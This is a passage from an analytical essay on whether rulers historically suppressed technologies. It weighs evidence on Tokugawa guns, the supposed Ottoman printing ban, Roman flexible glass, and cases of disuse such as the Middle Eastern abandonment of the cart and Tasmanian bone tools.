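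Andrade and Hoffman disagree about when and why Europe pulled ahead, but both find that guns stop improving when a ruler has nobody to fight, which is the claim that matters for restraint. In Andrade's chronology, Chinese gun technology advanced quickly from 1350 to 1450 and from 1550 to 1683, when wars were frequent, and slowly in the quieter century between. China fell far behind Europe only in the eighteenth century, above all between about 1760 and 1839, when the Qing dynasty had no serious foreign enemy and fewer revolts than usual. Its military technology stagnated and even decayed. Andrade suspects that the frequency of war explains all this without Hoffman's extra conditions.

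Andrade's evidence also shows that dominance over neighbouring states does not guarantee the peace that restraint requires. An emperor with no rival state may still face rebels or pirates with guns. The Ming dynasty had no equal among its neighbours in 1550, but frequent wars pushed it to keep improving its firearms until it fell in 1644.

### What counts as a better gun

Kang (2025), in *Global History and the Measures of Early Modern Technology*, disputes the figures that claims of European superiority depend on. Kang argues that armies in different regions made and used guns differently, so a single productivity index cannot rank them. East Asian evidence suggests that soldiers could shoot accurately with smoothbore muskets, whose barrels lack the spiral grooves that steady a bullet in flight. Historians had assumed otherwise from European data and nineteenth-century ballistics.

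The criticism applies most strongly to the sixfold rise in French rates of fire. Shots per minute are a good measure of progress for an army that fires massed volleys, but not for one that trains its men to aim. Andrade quotes the Ming general Qi Jiguang, who praised the musket's accuracy and wrote, perhaps with exaggeration, that even ordinary shooters could hit the eye of a coin with it.

Hoffman has a partial answer in his price data, which do not depend on how soldiers fired. Cannon, muskets and pistols became cheaper relative to other manufactured goods and to the cost of making them, and he calculates that the productivity of French and English weapon-making grew by a median of 0.6 per cent a year between the late fourteenth and late eighteenth centuries. This is good evidence that Europeans got better at making their own guns, but Hoffman says he has no similar figures for the rest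 of Eurasia, so it does not show that Japanese or Chinese makers failed to improve theirs. His claim that Japan stopped innovating is therefore secure only for battlefield methods such as volley fire. Peacetime gunsmiths could have made more accurate barrels or better locks, and his measures would not show it.

### Divided regions that did not lead

India is the hardest case for the view that division produces invention. Diamond concedes that it was geographically more fragmented than Europe but less innovative, and concludes that an intermediate degree of fragmentation is best. Without a way to measure the right degree in advance, this rule can fit any result, because a region that fell behind can always be called too united or too divided. *Survival of the Weakest*, a formal study of competing societies and hegemonies, identifies the same gap in Diamond's account and questions his premise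 that Europe's geography favours competing states more than China's does. It seeks an explanation in how institutions evolve instead.

Hoffman's explanation is better because it identifies specific conditions to look for. Indian rulers had trouble taking resources out of local control, and powerful families fought over who should inherit a throne, so a victor might not keep what he had won. Because raising money was costly and victory was worth less, rulers spent little on war and so learned little from it. The British East India Company could raise more money at a lower political cost, and it conquered much of the subcontinent, partly by hiring away its opponents' best officers and their troops. But Hoffman has no data on Indian tax revenues, so the case that should decide between his model and Kennedy's simpler one depends on historians' descriptions. Andrade thinks that India probably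 did innovate rapidly in the eighteenth century, in which case there was no lack of innovation for Hoffman's extra conditions to explain.

This dispute is about who invents, so it does little to weaken the claim about restraint. Even on Hoffman's account, the Indian rulers who contributed few new weapons readily adopted other people's. They hired European officers and renegade experts and bought foreign arms because their neighbours were doing the same. Evidently, a divided region can fail to lead in a technology for a century even though none of its rulers dares to give it up.

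## The view that rulers block what threatens their power

Competition explains why the Ottoman sultans wanted guns, since their rivals in Europe and Asia had them. It does less to explain why the sultans were so slow to permit printing in Arabic script. Several economists have tried to explain such differences by asking whom each technology would weaken. In their view, a ruler accepts inventions that leave his power intact and blocks those that threaten him or the people who keep his subjects obedient.

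### Losing a livelihood and losing power

In the simplest version of the argument, resistance to new technology comes from people who lose money by it. Mokyr (1997) observes in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that nearly every invention leaves somebody worse off, and that the winners seldom compensate the losers, who are hard to identify and whose losses are hard to measure. The losers therefore have good reason to take the decision about whether to adopt an invention away from the market. A weaver cannot stop his neighbour from buying a new loom unless a guild, a court or a king forbids it.

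Mokyr finds that people fight harder for their skills than for their machines. When steam power came to Lancashire, the owners of watermills could make up their losses by buying steam engines. An older craftsman could not replace a lifetime's training so easily. European craft guilds protected such men by fixing prices, prescribing methods and limiting entry to the trade. In the 1560s, three Parisian coppersmiths invented a better helmet, but the armourers held the exclusive right to make defensive equipment and King Charles IX had to overrule them. The samurai's resentment of guns, as Perrin describes it, fits Mokyr's argument well. *Innovation and Its Enemies* (Mokyr, 1996) argues that resistance can be rational and may even benefit society by keeping it stable.

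In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) doubt that people who lose income to a new technology can often block it. They point out that the Luddites, skilled English weavers whom machines had put out of work, failed to stop mechanization. They argue that a group strong enough to block an invention would do better to allow it and tax the profits, unless the group might lose its power to tax as a result. They therefore expect opposition to succeed when it comes from people who hold political power and fear losing it.

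Acemoglu and Robinson's main evidence is the spread of railways. By 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, but the Habsburg Empire had only 1,357 and Russia 501. They argue that industry threatened the incomes of landowners in all four countries, but that British and German landowners expected to stay in power and so let it grow. They also report that British land rents rose during the first half of the century, which weakens the comparison, because landowners who were getting richer had little reason to resist industry, however secure they felt.

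### The half-secure ruler

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) describe a "political replacement effect," in which a ruler may reject a technology that would increase his revenue because adopting it would make him easier to replace. The technology might enrich a rival group, as industry enriched manufacturers at the expense of landed nobles. It might also create unrest in new places. A ruler who knows which provinces are rebellious can station his troops there, but after an economic upheaval he may have to spread them thinly across the country.

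Suppose, using invented numbers, that adopting a technology would bring a ruler revenue of 120 if he keeps power, but leave him only a 70 per cent chance of keeping it. Adoption is then worth 84 to him on average. Blocking the technology would bring him only 100, but with a 95 per cent chance of keeping power, so it is worth 95. He blocks it because this raises his chance of keeping power by 36 per cent (from 70 to 95 per cent), while adoption would raise his revenue by only 20 per cent.

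With the same revenues, he chooses differently if his position is stronger or weaker:

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half secure | 70% | 95% | 84 | 95 | Block |
| Fully secure | 100% | 100% | 120 | 100 | Adopt |
| Strongly contested | 50% | 45% | 60 | 45 | Adopt |
| Half secure, with a foreign rival | 70% | 60% | 84 | 60 | Adopt |

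A fully secure ruler has nothing to fear from the technology, so he allows it and takes the extra revenue. A ruler who faces strong competition for power also allows it, because his subjects could easily replace him with someone who would. Blocking benefits only rulers in between, who are strong enough to survive if nothing changes but not if much does.

A foreign rival can change the half-secure ruler's decision because a backward country is easier to invade. In the last row, the rival cuts the ruler's chance of keeping power to 60 per cent if he blocks, so he adopts. He would still adopt if the rival also lowered his chance of keeping power after adopting, provided that chance stayed above 50 per cent.

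The full model derives these chances from three quantities. Adoption multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1. The strength of the ruler's position is μ, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much stronger that position is if he changes nothing. His chance of surviving is ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, with both kept between 0 and 1. The subtraction reflects his subjects' knowledge that a new ruler would adopt the technology. He blocks when

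½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α(½ + μ)

This cannot hold when μ is 0. The ruler also does not block when μ is ½ or more, because he is then certain to keep his throne if he adopts the technology. Acemoglu and Robinson add that income from land and serf labour makes blocking more likely, since a ruler who loses his throne also loses that income, and new technology does little to increase it.

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to Tokugawa Japan, though not to its treatment of guns. They interpret the shogunate's tight limits on foreign trade as a calculated effort to prolong its rule, which made sense until the American fleet arrived in 1853. But they offer no independent measure of how secure the shoguns were, which is the theory's greatest weakness. Without such measures, almost any ruler who blocked a technology can be classed afterwards as half secure. They class Britain's aristocracy as secure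 and Russia's tsar as insecure, although the tsar personally appointed every minister and had to approve every policy. A historian who did not already know how the tsar treated railways might well have classed him as secure. Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations speculative and ask for quantitative measures of political competition.

### Guns and printing in the Ottoman Empire

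Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin explain Ottoman policy less by how secure the sultan was than by who helped him rule, a group they call legitimizing agents. Clergy may persuade people that the ruler has a right to their taxes, and soldiers may make it dangerous not to pay. A technology that weakens these agents can raise output but leave the ruler with a smaller share of it.

In the model that Coşgel and colleagues published in 2012, the ruler decides how productive a use of the technology to permit. If θ is output relative to its present level, his revenue is proportional to

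θ × e^(kθ)

where k is positive if the technology strengthens his agents and negative if it weakens them. When k is positive or only slightly negative, he allows every use. When k is below −1, he bans the technology entirely. In between, he permits uses only up to θ = −1/k. If k is −0.5, for example, and the best use would triple output, he collects most by letting it double. The model can therefore explain licensing and censorship as well as outright bans.

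Guns strengthened the sultan's agents because the Ottoman army collected taxes as well as fighting. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2009) argue in *Guns and Books* that firearms made soldiers better at both jobs. Provincial cavalrymen took their pay directly from the peasants as taxes, and almost two-thirds of the tax farmers (contractors who collected revenue) in the registers of 1603–4 were of military origin. The Ottomans first encountered firearms in the 1380s. The Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them within a few decades, and most Janissaries carried guns by the mid-sixteenth century.

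The sultans also tried to stop the public from using guns, but only partly succeeded. They recruited unemployed young men as armed irregulars, and when a campaign ended and the pay stopped, some of them joined bandits or rebels. The theory accounts well for the policy of arming the Janissaries, which strengthened the sultan, while trying to keep guns from people who might use them against him.

Printing threatened a different group of the sultan's agents, the religious scholars. They supported his right to rule mainly through sermons and speeches, and helped him control the few books in public libraries. *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) argues that cheap books in Ottoman Turkish would have broken the scholars' monopoly on transmitting knowledge. Books in Hebrew posed no such danger, and Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal were able to open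 a press in Istanbul in 1493. European kings had less reason to protect the clergy from printing, because they had begun to rely less on the Church for legitimacy more than a century before Gutenberg. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press there by only twenty years.

The same theory suggests why the policy later changed. During the seventeenth century, corruption damaged the religious establishment's reputation, and a few families came to dominate its highest posts. The sultans relied increasingly on provincial notables to collect taxes. These men owed their influence to representing local people and had little to lose from printed books. In 1726 the state began to let selected individuals print in Ottoman Turkish, though not on religious subjects.

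Coşgel and colleagues prefer this explanation to foreign pressure because of the dates. The permission came more than forty years after the failed siege of Vienna in 1683, the defeat historians most often cite as the shock that opened the Ottomans to western technology. They find a similar delay in Russia, which lost the Crimean War in 1856 but did not broadly favour industry until the 1880s. Between 1854 and 1884 the share of hereditary landowners on the State Council, a top layer of the bureaucracy, fell from 76 to 38 per cent.

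The delays are evidence against the simple view that defeat brings reform, but rivals may still have influenced Russia's rulers. Russia began extending its railways in the 1860s, mainly to move troops. Its rulers thus acted sooner on the technology that mattered most in war, as Dafoe's theory predicts.

### Which technologies, as well as when

Diamond's argument identifies when a ruler can safely refuse a technology, but gives little indication of which ones he will refuse. A hegemon with no foreign enemies could do without better guns, looms or presses. If the political economists are right, he will welcome a better loom unless it enriches his opponents, and will restrict the gun or the press if it weakens him or his agents. Their view also fits the Italian rulers who banned small wheellocks while arming their militias, since a pistol hidden under a cloak was more likely to threaten public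 order than a militiaman's gun.

The two views differ most about the safest rulers. Diamond considers them the freest to renounce weapons, but under the replacement effect, a completely safe ruler has no political reason to suppress anything. The replacement effect makes suppression most likely when a ruler is safe from invasion but has real opponents at home.

Early Tokugawa Japan seems to match that description, because the sea protected it while the regional lords kept their own armies. But according to Hoffman, the shoguns required the lords to keep guns. A shogun who feared that a lord would replace him should have disarmed the lords first, so the theory fits only if he feared armed commoners more or trusted other controls to restrain the lords.

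### A motive is not evidence of a ban

All these models explain why a ruler might want to block a technology, but they cannot show that he did. Some scholars who use them have treated the motive as proof. In their 2011 paper, Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge doubts about the supposed 1485 edict against printing. The Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so the scholar who reported it could not have seen it there. Coşgel and colleagues still conclude that a ban must have existed, since no printed books survive from the period.

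That inference is unsound, because books would also be missing if few people wanted to print or buy them. Coşgel and colleagues' own figures give some reason for doubt, since the presses published only 33 books in the eighteenth century after the state began to permit printing. Continued regulation may partly explain this, but long-suppressed demand should have produced more books. Their claim also became more cautious. In 2009 they wrote that the Ottomans had banned the press in the fifteenth century, but in the 2012 version they usually wrote of heavy regulation.

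In a footnote to his 1997 paper, Mokyr also mentions the famous case of Tokugawa Japan, where he says the government eliminated the production and use of muskets to keep a monopoly on violence. The motive is plausible, but he cites no evidence that production stopped.

The theory also requires rulers to foresee political effects that might take decades to appear. Lindvall (2017), in *Technology and Politics*, notes that Acemoglu and Robinson are concerned with the indirect political effects of technology. A ruler can see at once that a gun in a rebel's hands is dangerous, but a sultan in 1485 would have needed remarkable foresight to know that printing would weaken religious authorities. Coşgel and colleagues argue that later events proved such fears well founded, but this does not show that anyone had them at the time.

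The evidence from the nineteenth century is much better, because officials recorded their decisions and their reasons. When Emperor Francis I of Austria received plans for a steam railway, he refused "lest revolution might come into the country". The Russian finance minister, Count Kankrin, complained that railways "increase the equality among the social estates", and his government refused most applications for industrial loans. Yet such fears did not always lead to blocking. In 1842 Tsar Nicholas I overrode his ministers and commissioned a railway from St Petersburg to Moscow.

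## The view that the famous renunciations are mostly legends

Emperor Francis and Count Kankrin left a record of their objections to railways. Earlier rulers seldom did, and several historians now think some of the most famous bans never happened. According to these historians, a writer typically tells a striking story about a ruler who stopped a technology, and later writers repeat it, citing one another. Specialists who read the original records then find no ban, or a much smaller one.

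### How the Japanese story spread

According to Enomoto, historians of Japan had written little about the subject when Perrin published his account in 1979, and Japanese scholars began to argue against him only in the 1980s. Hisashi Fujiki and Koichi Takei used domain records to show that villagers had kept guns throughout the Tokugawa period. The title of Takei's 2010 book translates as *The Peasants Who Did Not Let Go of Their Guns*.

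They published in Japanese, which may excuse some English-language writers on gun policy for missing their work. The excuse is weaker after 2009, when David Howell, a historian of Japan, rejected Perrin's account in an English-language journal. Ashkenazi's chapter ranking Japan first for gun control came out in 2012. He misspelled the Japanese name for Hideyoshi's order against weapons, so he had probably not worked with Japanese sources. In 2017 the BBC World Service still traced Japan's gun law back several centuries. It interviewed Iain Overton, director of a London organization that works against armed violence, who said Japan had rewarded people for giving up guns as early as 1685.

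The story also spread to Japan. Fujiki complained that some Japanese academics had adopted Perrin's argument without doing archival research. Enomoto finds the story especially common among Japanese specialists in arms control and international relations, who tend to rely on English-language work.

Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the Allied occupation after 1945. The occupiers ordered the government to disarm the population, and officials at first resisted, arguing that the police already had civilian guns registered and under control. By the end of March 1946, the authorities had confiscated 384,212 hunting rifles, 897,786 swords and huge numbers of military weapons. An ordinance that year banned civilian guns in principle, with exceptions for hunting, and the present law, passed in 1958, descends from it. The number of hunting rifles confiscated is hard to reconcile with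 the view that Japan owes its gun laws to the samurai.

Enomoto's article is a secondary account, and she has a policy interest in the corrected history because she thinks Tokugawa licensing and record-keeping could offer practical lessons to the United States. But the historians she relies on cite gun counts from named domains in particular years, which other scholars can check.

### The sultans' decrees

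Nobody has produced the text of either decree against printing attributed to Bayezid II and Selim I. Schwartz traced the citations to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a Franciscan priest and cosmographer. In a chapter on Gutenberg, Thevet wrote that Bayezid had issued an ordinance in 1483 forbidding the Turks to use printed books, on pain of death, and that Selim had confirmed it in 1515. Thevet gave no source and was writing a century after the first supposed decree.

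Thevet was also an unreliable author. Blair (2023), in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, notes that he knew no Arabic. After he published an account of his voyage to the Americas, the man who had written it sued him. Thevet had lived in Constantinople for about a year around 1549, so he may have heard the story there. But Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq, the Habsburg ambassador to the city from 1554 to 1562, mentioned no such law when he discussed printing. He wrote that the Turks could not "be induced as yet to use printing" because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures in print.

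Leber's *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* gives further reasons to doubt the story. In 1483, the year of the supposed ban, Bayezid was given a printed geography book from Florence. The Jewish printers who set up in his capital ten years later blessed his reign in their first book. These facts make the story less likely but do not refute it. Thevet's ordinance applied to Turks, so Jewish printers could have worked under it, and Bayezid could have owned something he forbade to his subjects.

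Schwartz found two surviving early decrees on printing, neither of which bans it. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants importing books printed in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been breaking open their shipments and taking the books for little or no payment. In 1727 Ahmed III allowed a press in Istanbul to print in Ottoman Turkish.

The story changed as people repeated it. An 1848 article in *Chambers's Edinburgh Journal*, which Pearse (2009) reproduces in *Printing banned by Islam?*, claimed that Muslims had obeyed the decree "with equal ignorance and fanaticism". In the twentieth century the influential historian Bernard Lewis repeated the story of the ban, in English and in Arabic translation. History of Information's *Sultan Bayezid II Prohibits Turks from Printing* dates the decree to 1484 and applies it to Turks who operated presses.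 You On AI Field Guide's *The Ottoman Printing Ban* dates it to 1485, extends it to the whole empire and calls it the "canonical historical case of innovation resistance". Thevet reported an order against using printed books, but both of these accounts describe an order against printing them, and the empire-wide version would have made the Hebrew press of 1493 illegal.

Schwartz concluded, correctly, that the available sources do not support the claim that the sultans banned printing. This does not prove that they never did, because the surviving edicts start only in 1553 and so would not include a decree from 1483. The reasons to doubt that there was a ban are that the only early witness to one is a poor one and that better-informed Europeans did not mention it.

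### Signs of obstruction

There is fair evidence that the Ottomans stopped non-Muslims from printing in Arabic script before Muslims began doing so in the 1720s. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who visited Istanbul in the late 1540s, wrote that Jews could print in many languages but were not allowed to print in Turkish or Arabic. Leber is wary of this report because Belon also credited Jewish printers with books in Latin, Greek and German, and she finds no evidence that they used anything but Hebrew letters at the time.

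*The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) cites Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector who planned in 1634 to print a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin. He had to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters because nobody in the country printed in Arabic type and "the Turks do not want it". Roman is a better witness because he had no obvious reason to invent an obstacle to his own project.

Schwartz's best source for the claim that there was no ban also reports obstruction of printing. Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian soldier and scholar who dealt with the Ottomans for twenty years from the 1680s, denied that any prohibition kept the Turks from printing. In the next lines, which Pearse translates, Marsigli says the Turks wanted to protect the livelihoods of tens of thousands of copyists, and had said so to Christians and Jews who hoped to introduce printing for profit. Pearse concludes that there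 was "plainly a ban in practical effect".

His conclusion goes too far, because Marsigli describes refusals to outsiders. Language Hat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?* quotes the historian Anton Howes, who found that the evidence of suppression overwhelmingly concerns non-Muslims and so cannot explain why Muslims did not print. One report might fill this gap. In 1747 Baron Joseph von Petrasch wrote that a plan for a press under Mehmed IV (r. 1648–1687) had failed because scribes and scholars opposed it. But he was writing at least sixty years later and named no source beyond "Turkish writings". The restriction on outsiders also did not hold everywhere, since Sabev describes a Christian press at Aleppo that printed in Arabic script between 1706 and 1711.

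In 1727 the sultan permitted Said Efendi, an Ottoman official, and İbrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam, to print books. The empire's highest religious authority had already ruled that printing was lawful. The sultan's decree excluded books on Islamic law, theology, Qur'anic commentary and the traditions of the Prophet, and he appointed religious scholars to check the proofs.

The sultan's decree permitting Müteferrika's press could suggest that Muslims had previously been forbidden to print, since Sabev knows of no such permit for any Jewish or Christian press. However, the decree does not mention an earlier ban, and Müteferrika had a commercial reason to want the sultan's approval. He reproduced the decree in the first book he printed, and Schwartz argues that he used it to promote his press. Müteferrika also claimed that Ottoman statesmen had often considered setting up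 a press but had found nobody who knew the craft.

The clearest case of suppression concerns the Qur'an. Sabev quotes an Ottoman document of 1872 stating that existing regulations forbade people to print or trade in it and that officials should confiscate any copies. The first officially approved printed edition appeared two years later. The ban fits Coşgel and colleagues' theory that sultans protected the religious scholars who gave them legitimacy, because it kept the scholars' own texts from printers, who could still print dictionaries and histories.

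### Whether there was a market

Low demand for printed books could explain most of the long delay in Ottoman printing. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome published several works by Muslim scholars in Arabic. An eighteenth-century inventory that Sabev cites still listed 1,967 unsold copies of a commentary on Euclid and 810 of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*. In Istanbul in the 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a bookseller struggling to sell the printed Avicenna even though handwritten copies cost far more.

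Arabic type was also expensive. Its letters join and change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type. According to Howes, a European type case was about three feet wide and had some 150 compartments, while one from an early Ottoman press was reportedly eighteen feet wide and had 900. Müteferrika printed 12,500 copies of seventeen works between 1729 and 1742. His successors produced only one reprint before the press closed, which İstanbul Tarihi attributes to low sales and too few readers.

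These sales figures are weaker evidence than they look, because none of the books belonged to the largest part of the market. Leber notes that the empire's Jewish and Armenian presses earned most of their income from religious and prayer books, which the decree of 1727 barred Müteferrika from printing. His poor sales therefore cannot show how a Muslim press would have done if it could have printed anything.

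Some religious scholars supported printing, at least by then. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that two senior judges took over the press after Müteferrika died, and that scholars and calligraphers later helped to run its successors. This is good evidence that the clergy did not fight printing to the end, but we can infer little from it about what their predecessors wanted in 1500. Printing was most likely delayed because type was expensive, users of manuscripts were satisfied with them, and officials distrusted foreign printers and wanted to protect sacred texts.

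### Tiberius and the unbreakable glass

The Roman story of flexible glass is even harder to test than the Ottoman one. Three ancient writers tell it, and they disagree about who the inventor was, what happened to him and why.

| Text | Inventor | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petronius's novel, probably from the reign of Nero (54–68) | A glassworker who hammers a dent out of a cup | The emperor had him beheaded | Gold would become as cheap as dirt |
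| Pliny's encyclopedia, from the late 70s | An unnamed craftsman | Someone destroyed his workshop | Copper, silver and gold would lose value |
| Cassius Dio's history, from the early third century | An architect who had lost Tiberius's favour | The emperor had him killed | No concern about metals |

Strange History's *Flexible Glass in Tiberius’ Rome* (2011) argues that there may be some truth behind the tale of flexible glass. Pliny wrote only about forty years after the supposed event, and Petronius probably wrote earlier still. But both men could have been repeating the same rumour, so they may not be independent sources. According to Ancient Pages (2023), Pliny made clear that he did not believe anyone had invented such glass. Petronius was writing comic fiction, and Dio lived two centuries after Tiberius.

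*Remarkable Glass is the Stuff of Legends from Ancient Rome*, from the glassmaker Corning, also says that the material probably never existed, and Eggert found no composition that would behave as the story requires. If there was no such glass, Tiberius had nothing to suppress. The tale is better evidence of what Romans were ready to believe about him, and of their idea that a ruler might destroy an invention to protect the value of his metals.

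Suetonius's story about Vespasian and the columns is easier to believe, because a cheaper way of moving heavy stone is plausible and the emperor rewards the engineer. But Suetonius wrote some forty years after Vespasian's death, and he may have shaped the story to illustrate the emperor's generosity, since he tells it alongside examples such as salaries for teachers and gifts to poets. Even if he reports the conversation exactly, it shows an emperor turning down one offer for one building project, and nothing in it suggests a general policy against labour-saving devices.

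### Why the stories last

A ban is a satisfying explanation for why something did not happen. A reader who wonders why the Ottomans printed so little will remember a decree with a death penalty more easily than the price of type. People can also treat a lack of evidence as support for such stories, for example by taking the absence of flexible glass as a sign that Tiberius got rid of it. Coşgel and colleagues similarly inferred a printing ban from the absence of printed books.

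Such stories also appeal to people with very different aims. Schwartz thinks early modern Europeans used the printing ban to explain why the Ottomans seemed inferior to them. The English diplomat Paul Rycaut wrote in 1668 that the Turks had "absolutely prohibited" printing because learning would endanger their tyrannical government. According to Blair, Ahmed Cevdet, a nineteenth-century Ottoman historian, blamed a religious faction for delaying the spread of the press. Cevdet and other reform-minded writers used this history to argue that a modern society had to limit the influence of religion.

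Denying the story can be just as useful as telling it. Daily Sabah (2017), a Turkish newspaper, says the idea that religious authorities kept printing out is false and dates from the Republic period, after the empire had fallen. This defends the Ottoman clergy and blames the secular republic, but the dating is wrong, because Busbecq gave a religious explanation more than three and a half centuries before the republic existed.

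Defenders of the old stories can fairly reply that an exaggerated account may still have a true core, which is a good argument when there is separate evidence for that core. Ottoman officials did restrict the printing of the Qur'an, and Tokugawa domains did register villagers' guns. But these facts support smaller claims than those in the legends. A register of guns suggests that villagers still had them, and a rule about sacred books leaves printers free to publish others. The Tiberius story has no separate evidence, and without the beheading and the dented cup it is only a rumour about glass.

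Some of the old bans were real, though. The text of the Lateran council's canon against crossbowmen and archers survives, and historians can document the Italian laws against wheellocks. It is unclear whether people obeyed these bans.

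## How to tell suppression from disuse, non-adoption and loss

A society may lack a technology because its ruler suppressed it, or because people stopped using it, never wanted it or forgot how to make it. The absence looks much the same in every case, so historians need other evidence to tell the causes apart. They can learn what that evidence looks like from cases in which no ruler had to forbid anything.

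### The cart and the camel

One of the largest of these absences was that of wheeled vehicles in the Middle East. In *Camels and Deserts*, Bulliet (2012), a historian of the Islamic world, recalls realizing in the summer of 1967 that he had never met a reference to one in his years of studying classical Arabic. The ancient Middle East had been full of chariots and ox-carts. According to Columbia News' *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*, he concluded that wheeled vehicles disappeared between about 200 and 500 and in most areas did not return until after 1800. Potters still used wheels and Syrians still used waterwheels, so people had neither forgotten the principle nor turned against it.

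People clearly could have kept using carts, but *Why They Lost The Wheel* (Bulliet, 1973) explains their disappearance without a state ban. It cites a price edict issued by the Roman emperor Diocletian, under which camel transport cost about 20 per cent less than wagons. Camels ate desert plants that were otherwise useless, their saddles took little wood in a region short of timber, and nomads bred them. Official prices may differ from what carters charged, but they are unusually good evidence for so old a case, because the officials who drew up the list were not trying to explain why carts disappeared.

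The geographic evidence also supports him. Ox-carts survived where people could not breed camels, such as on the Caspian coast of Iran. They disappeared on both sides of the Roman-Persian frontier, which no single ruler's ban could have achieved.

The timing is harder to explain, since pack camels had been cheaper than carts for centuries before carts disappeared. Castro and Yazdani (2023), in *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia*, quote Bulliet's explanation from *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975). He argued that a new saddle let camel riders use better weapons, which helped the nomads gain military power in the desert and take over the caravan trade. They then mixed with settled farmers, who began to hire their camels. Macdonald, in *Was there a “Bedouinization of Arabia”?*, objects that there is no evidence that Arabian nomads ever fought from camelback if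 they could dismount or find a horse. If he is right, the first step of Bulliet's explanation is wrong and the timing is again unexplained. The price difference does not depend on the saddle, so it remains the best explanation of why camels replaced carts.

By Bulliet's own evidence, Middle Eastern farmers and merchants gave up expensive wagons one by one, and nobody decided that the region should have no wagon makers. The change was less deliberate than he suggested in 1973, when he wrote that Middle Eastern society "wilfully abandoned" the wheel. Disuse became loss when the craft died out, along with some of its vocabulary. In a passage of his book that Scriptural Mormonism (2021) reprints, Bulliet compares a Syriac word that could mean a wheeled vehicle with its Arabic relative, which can mean a riding animal, a saddle or a ship, but not a wheeled vehicle. He infers that the older meaning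 had disappeared by the time Arabic spread into Syriac-speaking lands.

### Wheels without carts in Mexico

Ekholm (1946), in *Wheeled Toys in Mexico*, gathered the known examples of small wheeled figures from before the Spanish conquest. He expected them to surprise readers, because scholars had often stressed that nobody in the New World knew the principle of the wheel. One such figure, Princeton University Art Museum's *Wheeled feline*, was made in Veracruz between 600 and 900. Diehl and Mandeville (1987), in *Tula, and wheeled animal effigies in Mesoamerica*, write that wheels were commonplace in pre-Columbian America only on these effigies.

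The figurines at least partly answer the first of the four questions. People who could put a clay animal on wheels could have thought of a cart, though they would still have had to build one strong enough to carry a load. Scholars offer practical explanations for why they didn't build carts. The magazine Cabinet lists the lack of draft animals and the rugged land.

The lack of draft animals only partly explains why Mexico had no carts, because people can push carts themselves. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) argues that the first wheeled vehicles were ore carts, which miners pushed through passages too narrow for oxen in Carpathian copper mines. If so, the lack of oxen explains the absence of ox-wagons in Mexico much better than the absence of handcarts. The terrain, or the ease of hiring porters,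 would have to explain the rest.

Their theory also shows how differently archaeologists can read similar objects. It rests partly on more than 150 clay mugs shaped like four-wheeled wagons, which Alacoque and colleagues take as copies of real vehicles. Nobody is as confident that the Mexican figures copy real vehicles, and with good reason, since the figures are animals and archaeologists have found real wooden wheels near the Carpathians from only slightly later. But wood often rots. The original axles of a wheeled effigy in the Bowers Museum have perished, and a cart made mostly of wood could have rotted too. Non-adoption is the most likely explanation, but it depends on nobody having found a cart so far.

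### Tasmania's bone tools

Diamond presents the disappearance of bone tools from Tasmania as a loss caused by isolation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this idea into a mathematical model. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most copies are worse than the original, by an amount α that is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary, with a spread of β, so occasionally a learner surpasses the teacher. A larger group has more of these lucky learners. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

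β(0.577 + ln N) − α

and the group keeps its skill only if N is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). Suppose that α is nine times β. The threshold is then about 4,550 people, so Tasmania's 4,000 would slowly get worse at the skill while a group of 10,000 improved. If α is only five times β, 83 people are enough.

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that the model largely held up under more conservative assumptions about how skills vary and how selectively people copy. But Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size mattered much less under a different definition of complexity, and we cannot tell from the available evidence which definition is right. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* also notes Read's finding that some small populations maintain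 highly complex technologies.

A more basic objection is that Henrich's model predicts the hardest skills will be lost first, which doesn't match the archaeology. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a recent review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made stone tools, clothes and canoes, all of them more complex. The timing also fits the model poorly, because by Diamond's dates the islanders had been cut off for some 7,000 years before the bone tools vanished.

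The hunter-gatherers may have stopped making bone tools because they no longer found them worthwhile. This is adaptive choice, one of the rival explanations, and it would make this a case of disuse. An archaeologist would find the same evidence in the layers whether or not it is correct. Suppression is the easiest explanation to reject, because a few thousand hunter-gatherers had no state that could have issued and enforced an order.

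### The sawmill ban that Parliament never passed

In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas attributes England's centuries without mechanized sawmills to a mistaken belief that they were banned. People did hold that belief, but the rest of the claim is too strong.

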